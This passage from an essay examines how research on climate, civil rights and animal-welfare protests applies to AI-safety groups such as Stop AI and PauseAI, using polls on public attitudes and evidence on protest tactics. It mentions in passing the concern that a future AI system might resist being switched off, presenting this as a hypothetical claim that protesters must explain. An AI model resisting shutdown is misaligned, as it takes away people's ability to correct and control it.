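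The polls also suggest that people who want AI to slow down may disagree about what should happen next. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Almost as many say the same about protecting American workers, so someone who wants AI to slow down may be thinking mainly about jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Fox News found voters divided over who should oversee it, with 28 percent choosing the technology industry itself, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. Many people agree with campaigners about the speed of AI, but campaigners still have to persuade them to support a particular law.

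### How well the findings carry over to AI

AI protest is much less familiar than climate protest. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about one in four adults use chatbots every day, but probably few of them have heard of Stop AI. People who know little about a movement may form their first impression of it from a blockade. A blockade could therefore reduce their liking for the movement more than in the climate experiments, where many participants already had firm opinions. But an unknown cause also gains more from attention. Stanford's account of Willer's research suggests that a new movement could use extreme tactics to get noticed and then switch to milder ones. That is reasonable advice, but the experiments didn't test it, and a group may find its early reputation hard to lose.

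Low familiarity also weakens the radical flank effect, because people can't think better of PauseAI by comparison with Stop AI unless they know the two are different. Social Change Lab itself suggests the effect may work best in large movements, where the difference between groups is clearer. PauseAI would probably gain most from a blockade if articles about the blockade also mentioned PauseAI's lawful alternative.

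The comparison with civil rights protests is weakened by the technical nature of the claim behind AI protests. Viewers could see police beating peaceful people, but nobody can see that a future AI system would resist being switched off, so protesters have to persuade people to trust an explanation, often an expert's. Scientists who join protests seem to risk less than they might fear. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (2025) tested reactions to environmental scientists who either endorsed protests against oil and gas drilling or took part in them. As *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (2026) explains, taking part did no detectable harm to the scientists' credibility compared with endorsing the protest. But neither did much to increase support for climate policies, the activists or environmental charities. Coxon or David Krueger can probably protest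 outside Anthropic without losing the public's trust, though they may not persuade many people.

Protesters can choose targets easily because there are only a few frontier AI companies, but there is little good evidence on protests against companies. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* finds promising case histories of protests that put pressure on companies and governments. It has no robust data separating the effect of protest from that of other tactics, and it considers the evidence insufficient to say that protests reliably win concessions from companies. Animal campaigners have also often asked for changes that a company could make while staying in business, such as buying eggs from cage-free hens. Asking an AI company to add a warning label is a similar request, but asking it to halt AI research is a different kind of demand.

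International competition is the biggest difference between the AI safety movement and the movements that researchers have studied. The British government could stop issuing North Sea oil licences, and Congress could pass a civil rights law, without another country's agreement. An American ban on RSI would not bind Chinese companies, so opponents can always argue that it would give those companies the lead. The polls suggest that this argument is weaker with voters than with politicians. Slightly fewer than half of adults in the AP-NORC survey rated competition with China as highly important, far fewer than wanted AI kept under human control. But even if a protest persuaded every American voter, the US government would still have to negotiate a treaty.
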